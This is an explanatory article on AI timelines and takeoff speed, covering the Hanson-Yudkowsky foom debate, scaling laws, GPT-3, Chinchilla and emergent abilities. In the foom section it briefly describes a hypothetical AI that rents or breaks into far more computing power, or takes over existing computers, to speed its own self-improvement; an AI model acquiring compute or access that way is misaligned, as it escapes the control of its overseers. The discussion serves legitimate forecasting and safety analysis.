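# Short AI timelines and fast takeoff after GPT-3: how scaling changed the link between them

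## What AI timelines and takeoff speed measure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Forecasts about AGI usually address either timelines or takeoff speed. An AI timeline is an estimate of how long it will take to reach AGI or a similar milestone. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI will go from one high level of ability to another, for example from AGI to superintelligence, which is AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

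Before 2020, many people who thought AGI might come soon also thought it might come suddenly. They believed the field lacked only a few insights, which could arrive with little warning and change a great deal at once. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that owed much of its ability to its size, and more forecasters began to predict AGI soon based on the steady growth of computing power. Some of them expected AGI within years but smooth progress until then. Whether there were ever good reasons to link "soon" with "sudden" depends partly on what the words mean, and writers on AI have used them in several incompatible ways.

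### Timelines

A timeline is short if the milestone is near and long if it is far off, but there is no agreed cutoff between the two. Twenty years counted as short in the mid-2010s, while by 2026 even people who were not very worried about the dangers of AI often spoke of five or ten years.

Careful forecasts give a probability by a date, because a single year leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. For example, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the probability of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from an earlier estimate of around 15%. AI might well reach that milestone before it can do all other jobs, so comparing this estimate with a forecast for AGI requires an assumption about the time between the two.

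Unlike timeline forecasts, takeoff forecasts describe what happens if AI gets that far. Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, gives probabilities for takeoff if AGI arrives by 2100. Someone can have a firm opinion about takeoff, or none, whether they expect AGI next year or in seventy years. Forecasters treat the two as separate jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, lists timelines and takeoff speeds separately among the things the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, keeps under review.

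### Where the takeoff clock starts and stops

The best-known measure of takeoff speed comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It is the time between a machine reaching roughly human level and a machine becoming radically superintelligent. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Davidson's best guess is that AI will go from AGI to superintelligence in less than a year unless humanity chooses to go slower. Most of that range is only moderate on Bostrom's scale, which has a stricter standard for "fast" than everyday speech does.

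Other forecasters measure takeoff from a point before AGI. Davidson's main measure is the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. In the full report, written for Open Philanthropy (a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving), Davidson concedes that the starting point is fairly arbitrary. A lower threshold, such as 5%, might reflect a single success like automated driving, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. Still others measure how abruptly the growth of world output speeds up.

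The same future can count as a fast or a slow takeoff, depending on which capability levels mark the start and end. Suppose that AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks in 2030, that AGI follows in 2040, and that superintelligence follows in 2041. Takeoff takes ten years if measured from the first level to AGI, but one year if measured from AGI to superintelligence. Two people could agree on all three dates and still disagree about whether takeoff was fast, so a claim about takeoff speed means little unless it names both levels.

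Economic measures also depend on whether people use AI, not only on what it can do. A firm may own software that could do its accounts and still employ accountants. Davidson therefore separates "capabilities takeoff", the speed at which AI's abilities improve, from "impact takeoff", the speed at which its effects on some part of the world grow. New technologies have typically taken decades to show up in economic growth, and workers whose jobs are at stake will try to block them. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), uses a single definition that covers both how quickly AI becomes dramatically more powerful and how quickly it causes major changes in society. The combined definition is convenient for an introduction, but it is unclear how it applies to a world in which a laboratory has AGI and hardly anyone is using it.

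### Training compute, FLOP and effective compute

Much of the argument since 2020 has relied on quantities of computation. A computer trains a model by repeatedly adjusting the many numbers inside it until the model's outputs fit the training data. Each arithmetic operation this takes is a FLOP, and the model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

The totals are so large that forecasters count them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is two orders of magnitude larger than one of 10²⁴ FLOP, or 100 times as large.

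Raw FLOP understate progress, because researchers keep finding algorithms that get the same result from less arithmetic. Davidson cites an OpenAI estimate that algorithmic efficiency on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, doubled every 16 months, and a later estimate of 10 months from the research group Epoch. Effective compute combines both kinds of progress by multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency. If a laboratory uses ten times as many FLOP, with algorithms three times as efficient, its effective compute rises thirtyfold. The measure needs a fixed reference point, and Davidson uses the algorithms of 2020.

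Effective compute can therefore grow because developers spend more, because chips provide more computation per dollar, or because algorithms improve. It measures what goes into a model, so a forecast that uses it to predict ability also has to assume how much ability a given amount produces.

### Smooth progress can be fast

Whether progress is continuous depends on how it compares with what the earlier trend would have led one to expect. The research group AI Impacts defined this precisely in its study of past technologies, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above the earlier trend, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came. In its worked example, a measure of performance stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention has now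 raised it to 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least 100.

Whether a technology broke from its past trend depends on what is measured and which curve is fitted to the earlier data. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, yet AI Impacts found no clear sign that they were an advance in cost-effectiveness at all. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven discontinuities of ten years or more between 1637 and 1876 if the earlier trend is treated as a straight line or an exponential, but none if it is treated as a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate itself keeps rising. The choice of curve matters a good deal for AI because a process in which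 AI speeds up AI research might follow a hyperbola, and observers would then disagree about whether it broke from the trend or continued it.

None of this settles how long anything takes. Davidson's report reduces the duration of takeoff to a rough formula, distance divided by average speed, where the distance is the extra effective compute that the higher level of ability requires. Say that AGI needs 100 times the effective compute of some weaker kind of AI, a distance of two orders of magnitude. Davidson thinks effective compute in training runs will probably grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff and could grow a hundredfold. At the higher rate it rises by about 47% every month:

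| Months since the weaker AI | Effective compute (weaker AI = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 10 |
| 9 | 32 |
| 12 | 100 |

This is an ordinary exponential, with the same percentage gain every month, and AI crosses the whole distance in a year. At fivefold growth a year, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude, progress is just as smooth, but the same distance takes nearly three years.

The example also shows that the ten-year threshold, which was made for technologies like ships and bridges, is coarse for a field that moves as quickly as AI. If fivefold annual growth is the established trend, ten years of progress is a factor of almost ten million. Effective compute could jump a hundredfold overnight and be less than three years ahead of the trend, which is too little for AI Impacts to count. Smooth growth in compute also doesn't guarantee smooth growth in ability, since a model might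 gain some important skill only once it passed a certain size.

People still conflate speed and continuity. CeSIA distinguishes them in principle and describes all four combinations, including slow progress with sudden jumps. But it also associates slow takeoff with linear or exponential growth and fast takeoff with faster-than-exponential growth. By that association, the exponential growth in the table above would count as slow, even though it finishes within a year. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because "slow" has for years been used for scenarios that might be over sooner than the "fast" ones. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* records that the debate has partly moved to "continuous" and "discontinuous", and adds that continuous progress need not leave years between one level of AI and the next.

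The newer terms can also be misleading. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to view AGI as a discontinuous moment and now views the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. It also expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s, with the transformative impact starting within a few years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligent AI, published a reply by one of its writers, *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. The writer notes that "continuous" normally means "on trend" but is often misread as "slow and gradual", and that centuries of change compressed into a few years would be the opposite of slow. The writer is right about the word, but OpenAI says only when the transformation will start,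 not how long it will last. Reading its statement as centuries of change in a few years confuses a timeline with a takeoff speed.

### Four combinations

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set timelines against takeoff speed in a "two-by-two matrix" in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). Altman's clock runs from the first AGI to more powerful successors. With superintelligence as the end point and some invented dates, the matrix looks like this:

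| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline** | AGI in 2030, superintelligence in 2031 | AGI in 2030, superintelligence in 2050 |
| **Long timeline** | AGI in 2080, superintelligence in 2081 | AGI in 2080, superintelligence in 2100 |

All four combinations of timelines and takeoff speed are coherent. Someone who thinks that short timelines and fast takeoff go together expects either that pairing or long timelines with slow takeoff, and gives the other two combinations less probability than they would have if the questions were unrelated.

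The table does not distinguish continuous from discontinuous progress, so each cell could hold a smooth path or a jumpy one. Altman's phrase is "slow takeoff". *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, which tries to put his case as strongly as possible, adds the word "continuous" on the assumption that he probably meant this. The old belief that AGI would come soon and suddenly is also ambiguous, because "suddenly" can mean within a short time, far off the earlier trend, or both.

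### Why two beliefs might go together

Suppose a survey found that people with short timelines mostly expected a fast takeoff. That could come about in three ways.

A belief about takeoff speed may imply one about timelines. If takeoff starts at a level AI has not yet reached, and getting from there to AGI will take twenty years, then AGI is more than twenty years away. This implication holds only if takeoff is defined as ending at AGI. Altman defines it as starting at AGI, so under his definition takeoff speed does not imply how far away AGI is.

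A third belief might instead support both short timelines and fast takeoff. For example, someone might give even odds to a theory about how AI works. If the theory is true, they think AGI has a 60% chance of coming soon and takeoff has an 80% chance of being fast. If it is false, they put both chances at 20%. Within each case, timing and takeoff speed are independent. Overall, they give fast takeoff a 50% probability, but they should raise it to 65% if they learn that AGI is coming soon, because that is evidence for the theory.

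Belief in short timelines and belief in fast takeoff might also be correlated just because the same people happen to hold both. They read the same books and argue on the same forums, and someone who expects AGI to be both distant and gradual has less reason to write about it. Even a strong correlation in a survey would not give anyone a reason to change their mind about takeoff after hearing news about timelines, unless one belief implied the other or the same considerations supported both.

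Of the two warranted links, the implication holds as long as its premises do, whatever else people come to think about AI. The link through a third belief lasts only while that belief is in doubt. Once the person in the example learns whether the theory is true, news about timelines is no longer evidence about takeoff. Before 2020, the leading candidate for such a third belief was the view that AGI required a few undiscovered ideas.

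## Before 2020: AGI as a few missing insights

On this "key-insight view", computers are already fast enough, or soon will be, and researchers lack only a few ideas about how intelligence works. The view's best-known defender before 2020 was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at MIRI, and one of its most persistent critics was the economist Robin Hanson. The two debated on their shared blog in late 2008 and before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in 2011. MIRI collected both exchanges in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself fast enough to leave everyone else behind.

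According to Kaj Sotala's summary at the end of the book, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on a good deal, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, although progress so far did not strongly suggest it would appear in the next few decades. They disagreed about the chance that a single AI, programmed by hand, would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%.

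### Why a few insights could mean a jump

Yudkowsky used "insight" to mean knowledge that makes a wide range of problems far easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. At Jane Street he guessed that AI needed about ten more, each comparable to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. He was sure the number was not one or a thousand, and doubted that it was a hundred. He based the guess on leafing through an encyclopedia of cognitive science and judging how much of the subject people already understood, and he admitted it was hard to defend with evidence.

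Yudkowsky also had a more concrete argument from biology. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, most of it probably junk, and its roughly 30,000 genes have to build the whole body as well as the brain. Human and chimpanzee ancestors parted only about five million years ago, too little time for much new machinery to evolve. Yet only humans have science. To Yudkowsky, this suggested that a small change in the design of a mind can make an enormous difference to what it can do.

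None of that explains why the change should take weeks. For that he relied on two further ideas, about hardware and self-improvement.

Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second. Yudkowsky suspected that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer of the day, or even one from 1996, though he said he had no real numbers behind this. If he was right, the world already had a vast compute overhang, meaning computing power that existed or that someone could quickly buy, but that AI development had not yet used. Whoever found the last missing idea could use all of it at once.

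He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that improves itself so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. It then rents, or breaks into, ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times faster at improving itself, the fifty years become five, and every later improvement also runs on the larger hardware, which shortens the wait further.

Self-improvement was the more important idea. People have improved their tools and knowledge for thousands of years, but always with the same brains, whereas an AI could rewrite the part of itself that does the thinking. Yudkowsky compared this to the difference between spending the interest on a bond and reinvesting it. A bond that pays $10 a year yields $30 after three years if the owner spends the interest, but the total grows exponentially if the owner uses the interest to buy more bonds.

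With AI the effect might be even stronger. In 1996 Yudkowsky asked what would happen to the eighteen-month doubling time of computing power once computers did the research. If each doubling of speed halves the time the next one takes, the doublings take 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, and any number of them fits within three years. By 2008 he considered this a horrifyingly naive description of real research, and he no longer thought any equation could predict the path of a takeoff.

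Yudkowsky kept the qualitative conclusion that when improvements feed back into the thing that makes them, the process should either die out or explode. Steady progress at a pace people could follow would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, a narrow possibility he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole". He gave examples of the process dying out. A compiler, a program that translates code for the machine, can make itself faster by compiling itself, but only once. Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, improved some of its own rules of thumb and then stopped making progress. Yudkowsky thought such systems were too weak to keep improving themselves, but that a few good insights might enable a later one to do so without help.

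A reader who commented on *Hard Takeoff*, one of the original 2008 posts, spotted a weakness here. If nobody can predict the path in numbers, how can Yudkowsky say that it might take an hour or a day but not six months? He expected a "fast" rise to take weeks or hours because a computer at 2008 speeds could do 10¹⁵ operations, one after another, in a week. But the number of operations does not determine the number of discoveries, and an AI that has to run experiments or wait for deliveries cannot use all of those operations for thinking. Yudkowsky later wrote that a rise lasting two years would serve his argument just as well, so the case for a threshold did not depend on his guess that machine speed would shorten the rise to weeks.

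In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn the threshold into a question that researchers could study: if an AI uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, how much does it gain? The paper begins with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each time the team drew a control rod out a few inches, the reaction rose and levelled off. Then they drew it out another twelve inches, and the reaction kept rising. Each neutron now led to 1.0006 new ones on average, just above the break-even point of one, and the output doubled every two minutes.

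The output took two minutes to double only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced a multiplication factor of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. A small, smooth change in input can therefore push a process over a threshold, and how fast it then grows depends on the delays in the feedback loop. Yudkowsky warns that AI need not behave like uranium, but his AI scenarios follow the same pattern.

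In the "intelligence fizzle", each further gain in ability takes exponentially more computing power, and self-improvement fades. In the "intelligence combustion", AI adds to the growth of the whole economy, until it doubles somewhere between once a month and once a year. In the "intelligence explosion", an AI gets large returns quickly because it can rewrite its software or take over existing computers without first having to build chip factories. Yudkowsky argued for the explosion scenario but presented the size of the returns as an open problem.

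### Hanson's reply: many small pieces, spread widely

Hanson, too, expected machines to match people eventually and to make the economy grow much faster, but he doubted that a handful of ideas could let one project overtake the rest of the world.

His favorite example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools in the 1960s and used them to build better tools. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson argued that if tools that improve tools could let a small group get far ahead of everyone else, Engelbart's team should have done so. Instead the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped them much, because good tools also depend on thousands of small insights that a large community of builders and users collects over time.

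He thought minds were like that too. He distinguished a mind's architecture (its basic design) from its content (the facts, skills and routines that fill it). New York is a great city because of countless details, and nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to let someone build a better city in the desert. Likewise, an AI with a superb architecture and hardly any content would still have nearly everything to learn.

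Hanson also calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply its ability by about a million. He thought this was far too little for an AI to take over the world. Since there are nearly 10¹⁰ people, he estimated that an AI would need around ten orders of magnitude more capacity than one person. That takes 33 doublings even if the AI starts at human level, and in Yudkowsky's story it starts far below that.

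Small pieces also leak from team to team, and a team with thirty tricks of its own would face rivals with thirty others. If one idea mattered more than everything else, one team might well have it alone for a while. Cheap, fast computers would not give any team a lead, because its competitors could buy them too. Yudkowsky answered that AI projects of the time shared very little, and that it would be hard to transfer what one system had learned to another with a different design. Hanson expected that to change once AI became an industry and companies settled on common standards.

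Yudkowsky and Hanson both cited the gap between chimpanzees and humans as evidence for their views. Yudkowsky took it as proof of how much a slightly better architecture can do. Hanson thought the decisive change was language, which let people pass on what they learned and so accumulate content. If Hanson was right, human history shows that one change can start a long acceleration, but it gives no reason to think one mind could make all that progress alone in a few weeks. One case isn't enough to tell which interpretation is better.

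In 2008, Hanson thought history gave some reason to watch for a transition lasting several years, after which the world economy would grow a hundred or a thousand times faster than before. His guess at the new doubling time was a week to a month. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later retelling, describes his AI revolution as gradual, like the agricultural and industrial ones. That description is fair about where he thought progress comes from, but misleading about how fast he thought it could be.

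The disagreement was partly about whether growth rates or levels would jump. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, a 1998 mailing-list exchange, one writer objects that history shows sharp changes in growth rates but not in levels, and so lends little support to "AI gods in a few weeks".

### How one belief could support both "soon" and "suddenly"

The key-insight view can lead a person to expect AGI both soon and suddenly. If only a few ideas are missing and computers are already fast enough, someone could have the final idea next year. And if each idea makes up a large share of what is missing, the last one will improve AI a great deal at once.

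A toy model helps to check these steps. Suppose that *k* insights are missing, that researchers find them one at a time at an average rate of *r* a year, and that each closes an equal share of the gap between present AI and AGI. The expected wait for AGI is then *k*/*r* years, and the last insight closes 1/*k* of the gap.

| Missing insights (*k*) | Insights found per year (*r*) | Expected wait | Share of the gap closed by the last insight |
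|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 20 years | 50% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 200 years | 5% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 100 years | 50% |
| 20 | 1 | 20 years | 5% |

Among people who disagree only about how many insights AGI still needs, those with shorter timelines also expect a more sudden arrival. For example, if they all think researchers find one insight a decade, those who think two are missing expect AGI in 20 years with a large jump at the end, while those who think twenty are missing expect it in 200 years with hardly any jump.

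If AGI needs two more insights and researchers find one every fifty years, AGI is a century away, but the last insight still closes half the gap at once. Having few missing insights therefore implies that AGI will arrive suddenly, but it implies that AGI will arrive soon only if researchers find insights quickly enough. Fast discovery can also bring AGI soon without a jump, for example if twenty insights are missing and researchers find one a year.

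In the debate, Hanson asked how often powerful insights occur and how many of them AI would need. Yudkowsky replied that whether such insights exist is a very different question from whether anyone will find them in reasonable time.

Believing that AGI needs only a few more insights gives some reason to take early dates seriously, even for someone who doesn't predict them. If discoveries come at random, at an average of one a decade, two insights have about a 26% chance of both arriving within ten years. Twenty insights at an average of one a year have the same expected wait of 20 years, but only about a 0.3% chance of all arriving within ten, because short and long waits tend to average out over many discoveries.

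Yudkowsky's own estimate fits the model less well than one might expect. With ten insights missing, the last closes only a tenth of the gap, far short of a leap to overwhelming power, and at one insight a decade the expected wait is a century. His case for suddenness depended less on the number of insights than on two things the model leaves out, the overhang and the threshold for self-improvement. An insight that makes an AI able to do AI research by itself can set off an explosion however small its share of the original gap, whether it is the twentieth insight or the two-hundredth.

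By this reasoning, the overhang should make takeoff fastest if timelines are long, not short. Computers keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing idea, so the later they find it, the more unused computing power will be available and the faster AI can then improve.

### Who held both beliefs

Yudkowsky was much more willing to say that AI would arrive suddenly than to say when. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he gives the date of an intelligence explosion as an example of something people would like to know but probably can't. This follows from the rest of his view. If a desktop from 1996 was powerful enough for AGI, nobody can estimate how close AGI is from progress in chips since then, and there is no trend for predicting when someone will have the missing ideas.

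Long before GPT-3, people who did give dates for AGI often based them on computing power. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computation a human brain performs and projected when machines would catch up. As Yudkowsky tells it, Moravec expected supercomputers to have human-equivalent power by 2008 and was more or less right about the hardware, but human-level AI did not arrive with it. Yudkowsky blamed the poor state of AI theory, and suspected that Moravec had overestimated how much power a mind needs. Moravec's calculation gave a date for the hardware but left open how suddenly AI would improve afterwards. The reference article *AI takeoff* lists him among those who preferred a soft takeoff because they thought it safer and easier to engineer, though this doesn't mean he expected one.

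The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected a smooth takeoff. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he extrapolated the falling price of computation and expected machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He did not think this would immediately set off runaway growth in intelligence, since a mind with only human ability has human limits. The "singularity", his term for a profound transformation of human life, would follow in 2045, when the machine intelligence created in a year would far exceed all human intelligence of his own day. He expected exponential growth during the sixteen years in between, as people merged with their machines.

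Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, drew on Kurzweil's argument that computing power would keep growing exponentially. Around 2011, he forecast human-level AGI with a mean date of 2028. This forecast, too, was about when AGI would arrive, not how fast takeoff would be.

So the pairing of short timelines with fast takeoff was never universal. The most prominent theorist of sudden takeoff would not commit to AGI arriving soon, and fifteen years before GPT-3, Kurzweil predicted AGI within a few decades but expected progress to be continuous. We can't tell from a few famous writers how common the pairing was among their readers, many of whom may have taken their timelines from one writer and their views on takeoff from another.

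### How the debate's predictions have fared

Some of the debate's smaller predictions can now be checked. Hanson admired Cyc, Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and expected serious AI projects to borrow its contents. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless, and he was right about it, since today's leading models learn from ordinary text and don't need it. Hanson also thought that computer copies of scanned human brains were somewhat more likely to come first than AI that people program directly, but those copies are still far off.

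Hanson better predicted how the field would develop. Developers have largely converged on one neural network design, the transformer, and an improvement that one laboratory publishes can help many others. Yudkowsky's doubts about exchanging knowledge between AI systems have proved partly correct. Engineers can merge models that share a starting point, but they have no easy way to transfer what one large language model has learned to another that a different company trained from scratch.

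The evidence on the importance of human content is mixed. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying human games, which seems to favor architecture. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play against itself an unlimited number of times. Language models, which are far more general, got most of their knowledge from an enormous amount of human writing.

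Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson was clearly right about how many insights AI would need. Modern AI depends heavily on both a few simple, general ideas, as Yudkowsky might have hoped, and a great many small improvements, as Hanson expected. These results don't settle the debate's main question, which was what happens once AI can do AI research without people. The debate has continued since then. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a new case for gradual takeoff in 2018, and Steven Byrnes still defends a version of the key-insight view.

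The record on hardware is more one-sided. In 2011 Hanson wrote that most successes in AI come when computers get cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. The next year a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its basic method was decades old, but its makers had trained a much larger network than usual, using graphics chips built for video games. Through the rest of the decade, developers kept getting better results by training bigger models on more chips. Yudkowsky later attributed this to the researchers' limits rather than to intelligence itself, but it fit poorly with his guess that a 1996 desktop computer would be enough for AGI.

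## 2020: scaling laws, GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

By the end of the 2010s developers knew that scale helped, but few could have said by how much. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The team, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used up to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text.

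A language model learns by predicting the next token. Its loss measures how badly it predicts: the less probability the model gave to the token that really came next, the higher the loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased model size, data or compute, provided the other two were not holding the model back. A regularity of this kind is a scaling law. For compute it is

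L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, spent as efficiently as possible, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and on how it is split into tokens.

The exponent is small, so progress is expensive. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. The next factor of ten cuts what remains by another 11%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, roughly a million. Suppose a small model starts with a loss of 4, which means that it typically gives the right token a probability of e⁻⁴, or 1.8%:

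| Training compute | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 4.00 | 1.8% |
| 10× | 3.57 | 2.8% |
| 100× | 3.18 | 4.2% |
| 1,000× | 2.83 | 5.9% |
| 1,000,000× | 2.00 | 13% |

To lower the loss by the same percentage every year, developers therefore have to multiply their compute every year. The law held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, and the team saw no sign of it failing at the upper end.

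The details of a transformer's design mattered little. One with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. But the transformer itself was an improvement on LSTMs, an older type of network, which predicted tokens near the start of a passage just as well but fell behind on later ones.

Kaplan and colleagues also expected the law to break down eventually, because no model can predict text perfectly. Their equations contradicted each other at around 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Beyond that point, the loss they predicted from compute was lower than the amount of training data should allow.

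### GPT-3

OpenAI tested the trend on a much larger model in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2 had a year earlier. The two designs are nearly the same, the main difference being that some of GPT-3's layers use only part of the preceding text. The team also trained seven smaller versions and found that loss stayed close to the predicted curve for another two orders of magnitude of compute.

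GPT-3's abilities surprised people more than its lower loss did. Until then, developers usually adapted a language model to a particular task by training it further on thousands of labeled examples. With GPT-3, they could instead put a few examples, typically 10 to 100, in the prompt, followed by a new case for the model to complete. This is called few-shot learning, and it doesn't change the model's parameters. For example, if the prompt lists several English words with their French translations and then another English word, GPT-3 supplies the French.

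One of the tests was LAMBADA, in which a model has to guess the last word of a passage. Other researchers had recently cited it as evidence against scaling, since doubling the size of a model had improved the score by only 1.5%. With examples in its prompt, GPT-3 scored 86.4%, against a previous record of 68%. The same examples made the smallest version worse, so the ability to learn from a prompt also improved with size.

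GPT-3 was far from general. It did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and it scored 29.9% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, while a much smaller model with task-specific training scored 36.6%. A bug had also left some test questions in its training data, although Brown and colleagues found that this made little difference on most tests. Still, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, says participants found it remarkable that merely enlarging the model and its data had produced such abilities. Several expected further improvement from even larger models.

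### The scaling hypothesis

The pseudonymous writer Gwern gave the boldest reading of these results in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that intelligence comes from simple neural networks trained with simple methods on varied experience at a large enough scale. On this view, abilities that seem to need elaborate designs will appear on their own as networks grow. A few pioneers of neural networks had long believed something like it.

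Gwern also suggests why size might produce understanding. A small network with little data will memorize the answers to addition problems, because that is easy. But a scrape of the internet contains far more sums than any network can store. With enough data and training, the most efficient way to predict them all is to learn how to add. The same pressure could favor more general skills, up to learning new tasks from examples, which nobody had designed GPT-3 to do. This is a conjecture, and GPT-3's success is only indirect evidence for it.

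Gwern admitted that GPT-3 was a surprise. The curves had seemed to be starting to bend in several large models from other laboratories, and by 100 billion parameters it might have been hard to justify going further. GPT-3 passed that size with no visible bend. Gwern estimated that it cost around $5 million to train, which was cheap by the standards of governments and large companies, and that it used only twice the compute of AlphaGo Zero. Gwern thought models with trillions of parameters were affordable.

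If the hypothesis is true, building AGI doesn't require a new discovery. The date depends on how much developers spend and how quickly chips improve, and forecasters can extrapolate both trends. If AGI needs a million times the effective compute of today's best model, it is six years away if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and between twelve and thirteen years away if it grows threefold. Under the key-insight view, AGI was near because few ideas were missing, and finding the last one could cause a jump in capability. Under the scaling hypothesis, the timeline is short because compute is growing fast, and there is no missing idea whose discovery would cause such a jump.

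That reasoning has gaps. GPT-3 showed that more scale helped, but not that scale is enough. The hypothesis also doesn't specify how much scale AGI requires. A forecaster can use Kaplan's curve to predict a model's loss, but the curve doesn't show what loss would correspond to AGI, and the million in the example is invented. Open Philanthropy's "biological anchors" forecast, released in draft the same year, tried to estimate the scale required by comparison with the brain and with evolution.

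The curve also plots loss against compute, not time, so progress is smooth over the years only if spending on compute grows smoothly too. If a laboratory suddenly spends a hundred times as much as anyone before it, loss can fall abruptly while staying exactly on the curve. GPT-3 was ten times as large as any earlier model of its kind, and some people later argued that it had revealed a compute overhang.

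### The Chinchilla correction

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been using their compute inefficiently. Kaplan's results implied that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. After training over 400 models, Hoffmann's team concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, by a factor of about 3.2 each.

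To check this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on less than a quarter as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion parameters on a large range of tests.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to a technical choice. During training, developers gradually reduce the size of the adjustments they make to a model. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for these reductions in every run, so its losses for training on less data were higher than they needed to be. This contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small, and Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models can easily give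 misleading results. When they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each model size, they could see no scaling law, but with 256 they got an accurate one, even though their smallest models had only 4 million parameters.

For forecasters, Chinchilla refined the earlier scaling laws. Loss still fell predictably with compute, and a better training recipe got more ability from the same chips, which counts as growth in effective compute. Chinchilla also eased the contradiction that Kaplan had expected near 10²⁴ FLOP, which arose because training data grew too slowly, but developers would need much more text.

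### Do abilities improve as smoothly as loss?

Low loss is useful only for the abilities that come with it, so AGI would arrive smoothly only if abilities also improved smoothly. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that they might not. They compared loss to the size of an economy, which can grow steadily without revealing which inventions are behind the growth.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of apparently emergent abilities, meaning abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Versions of GPT-3 were very bad at three-digit addition until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, and then improved sharply. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with up to about 10²² FLOP did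 no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better.

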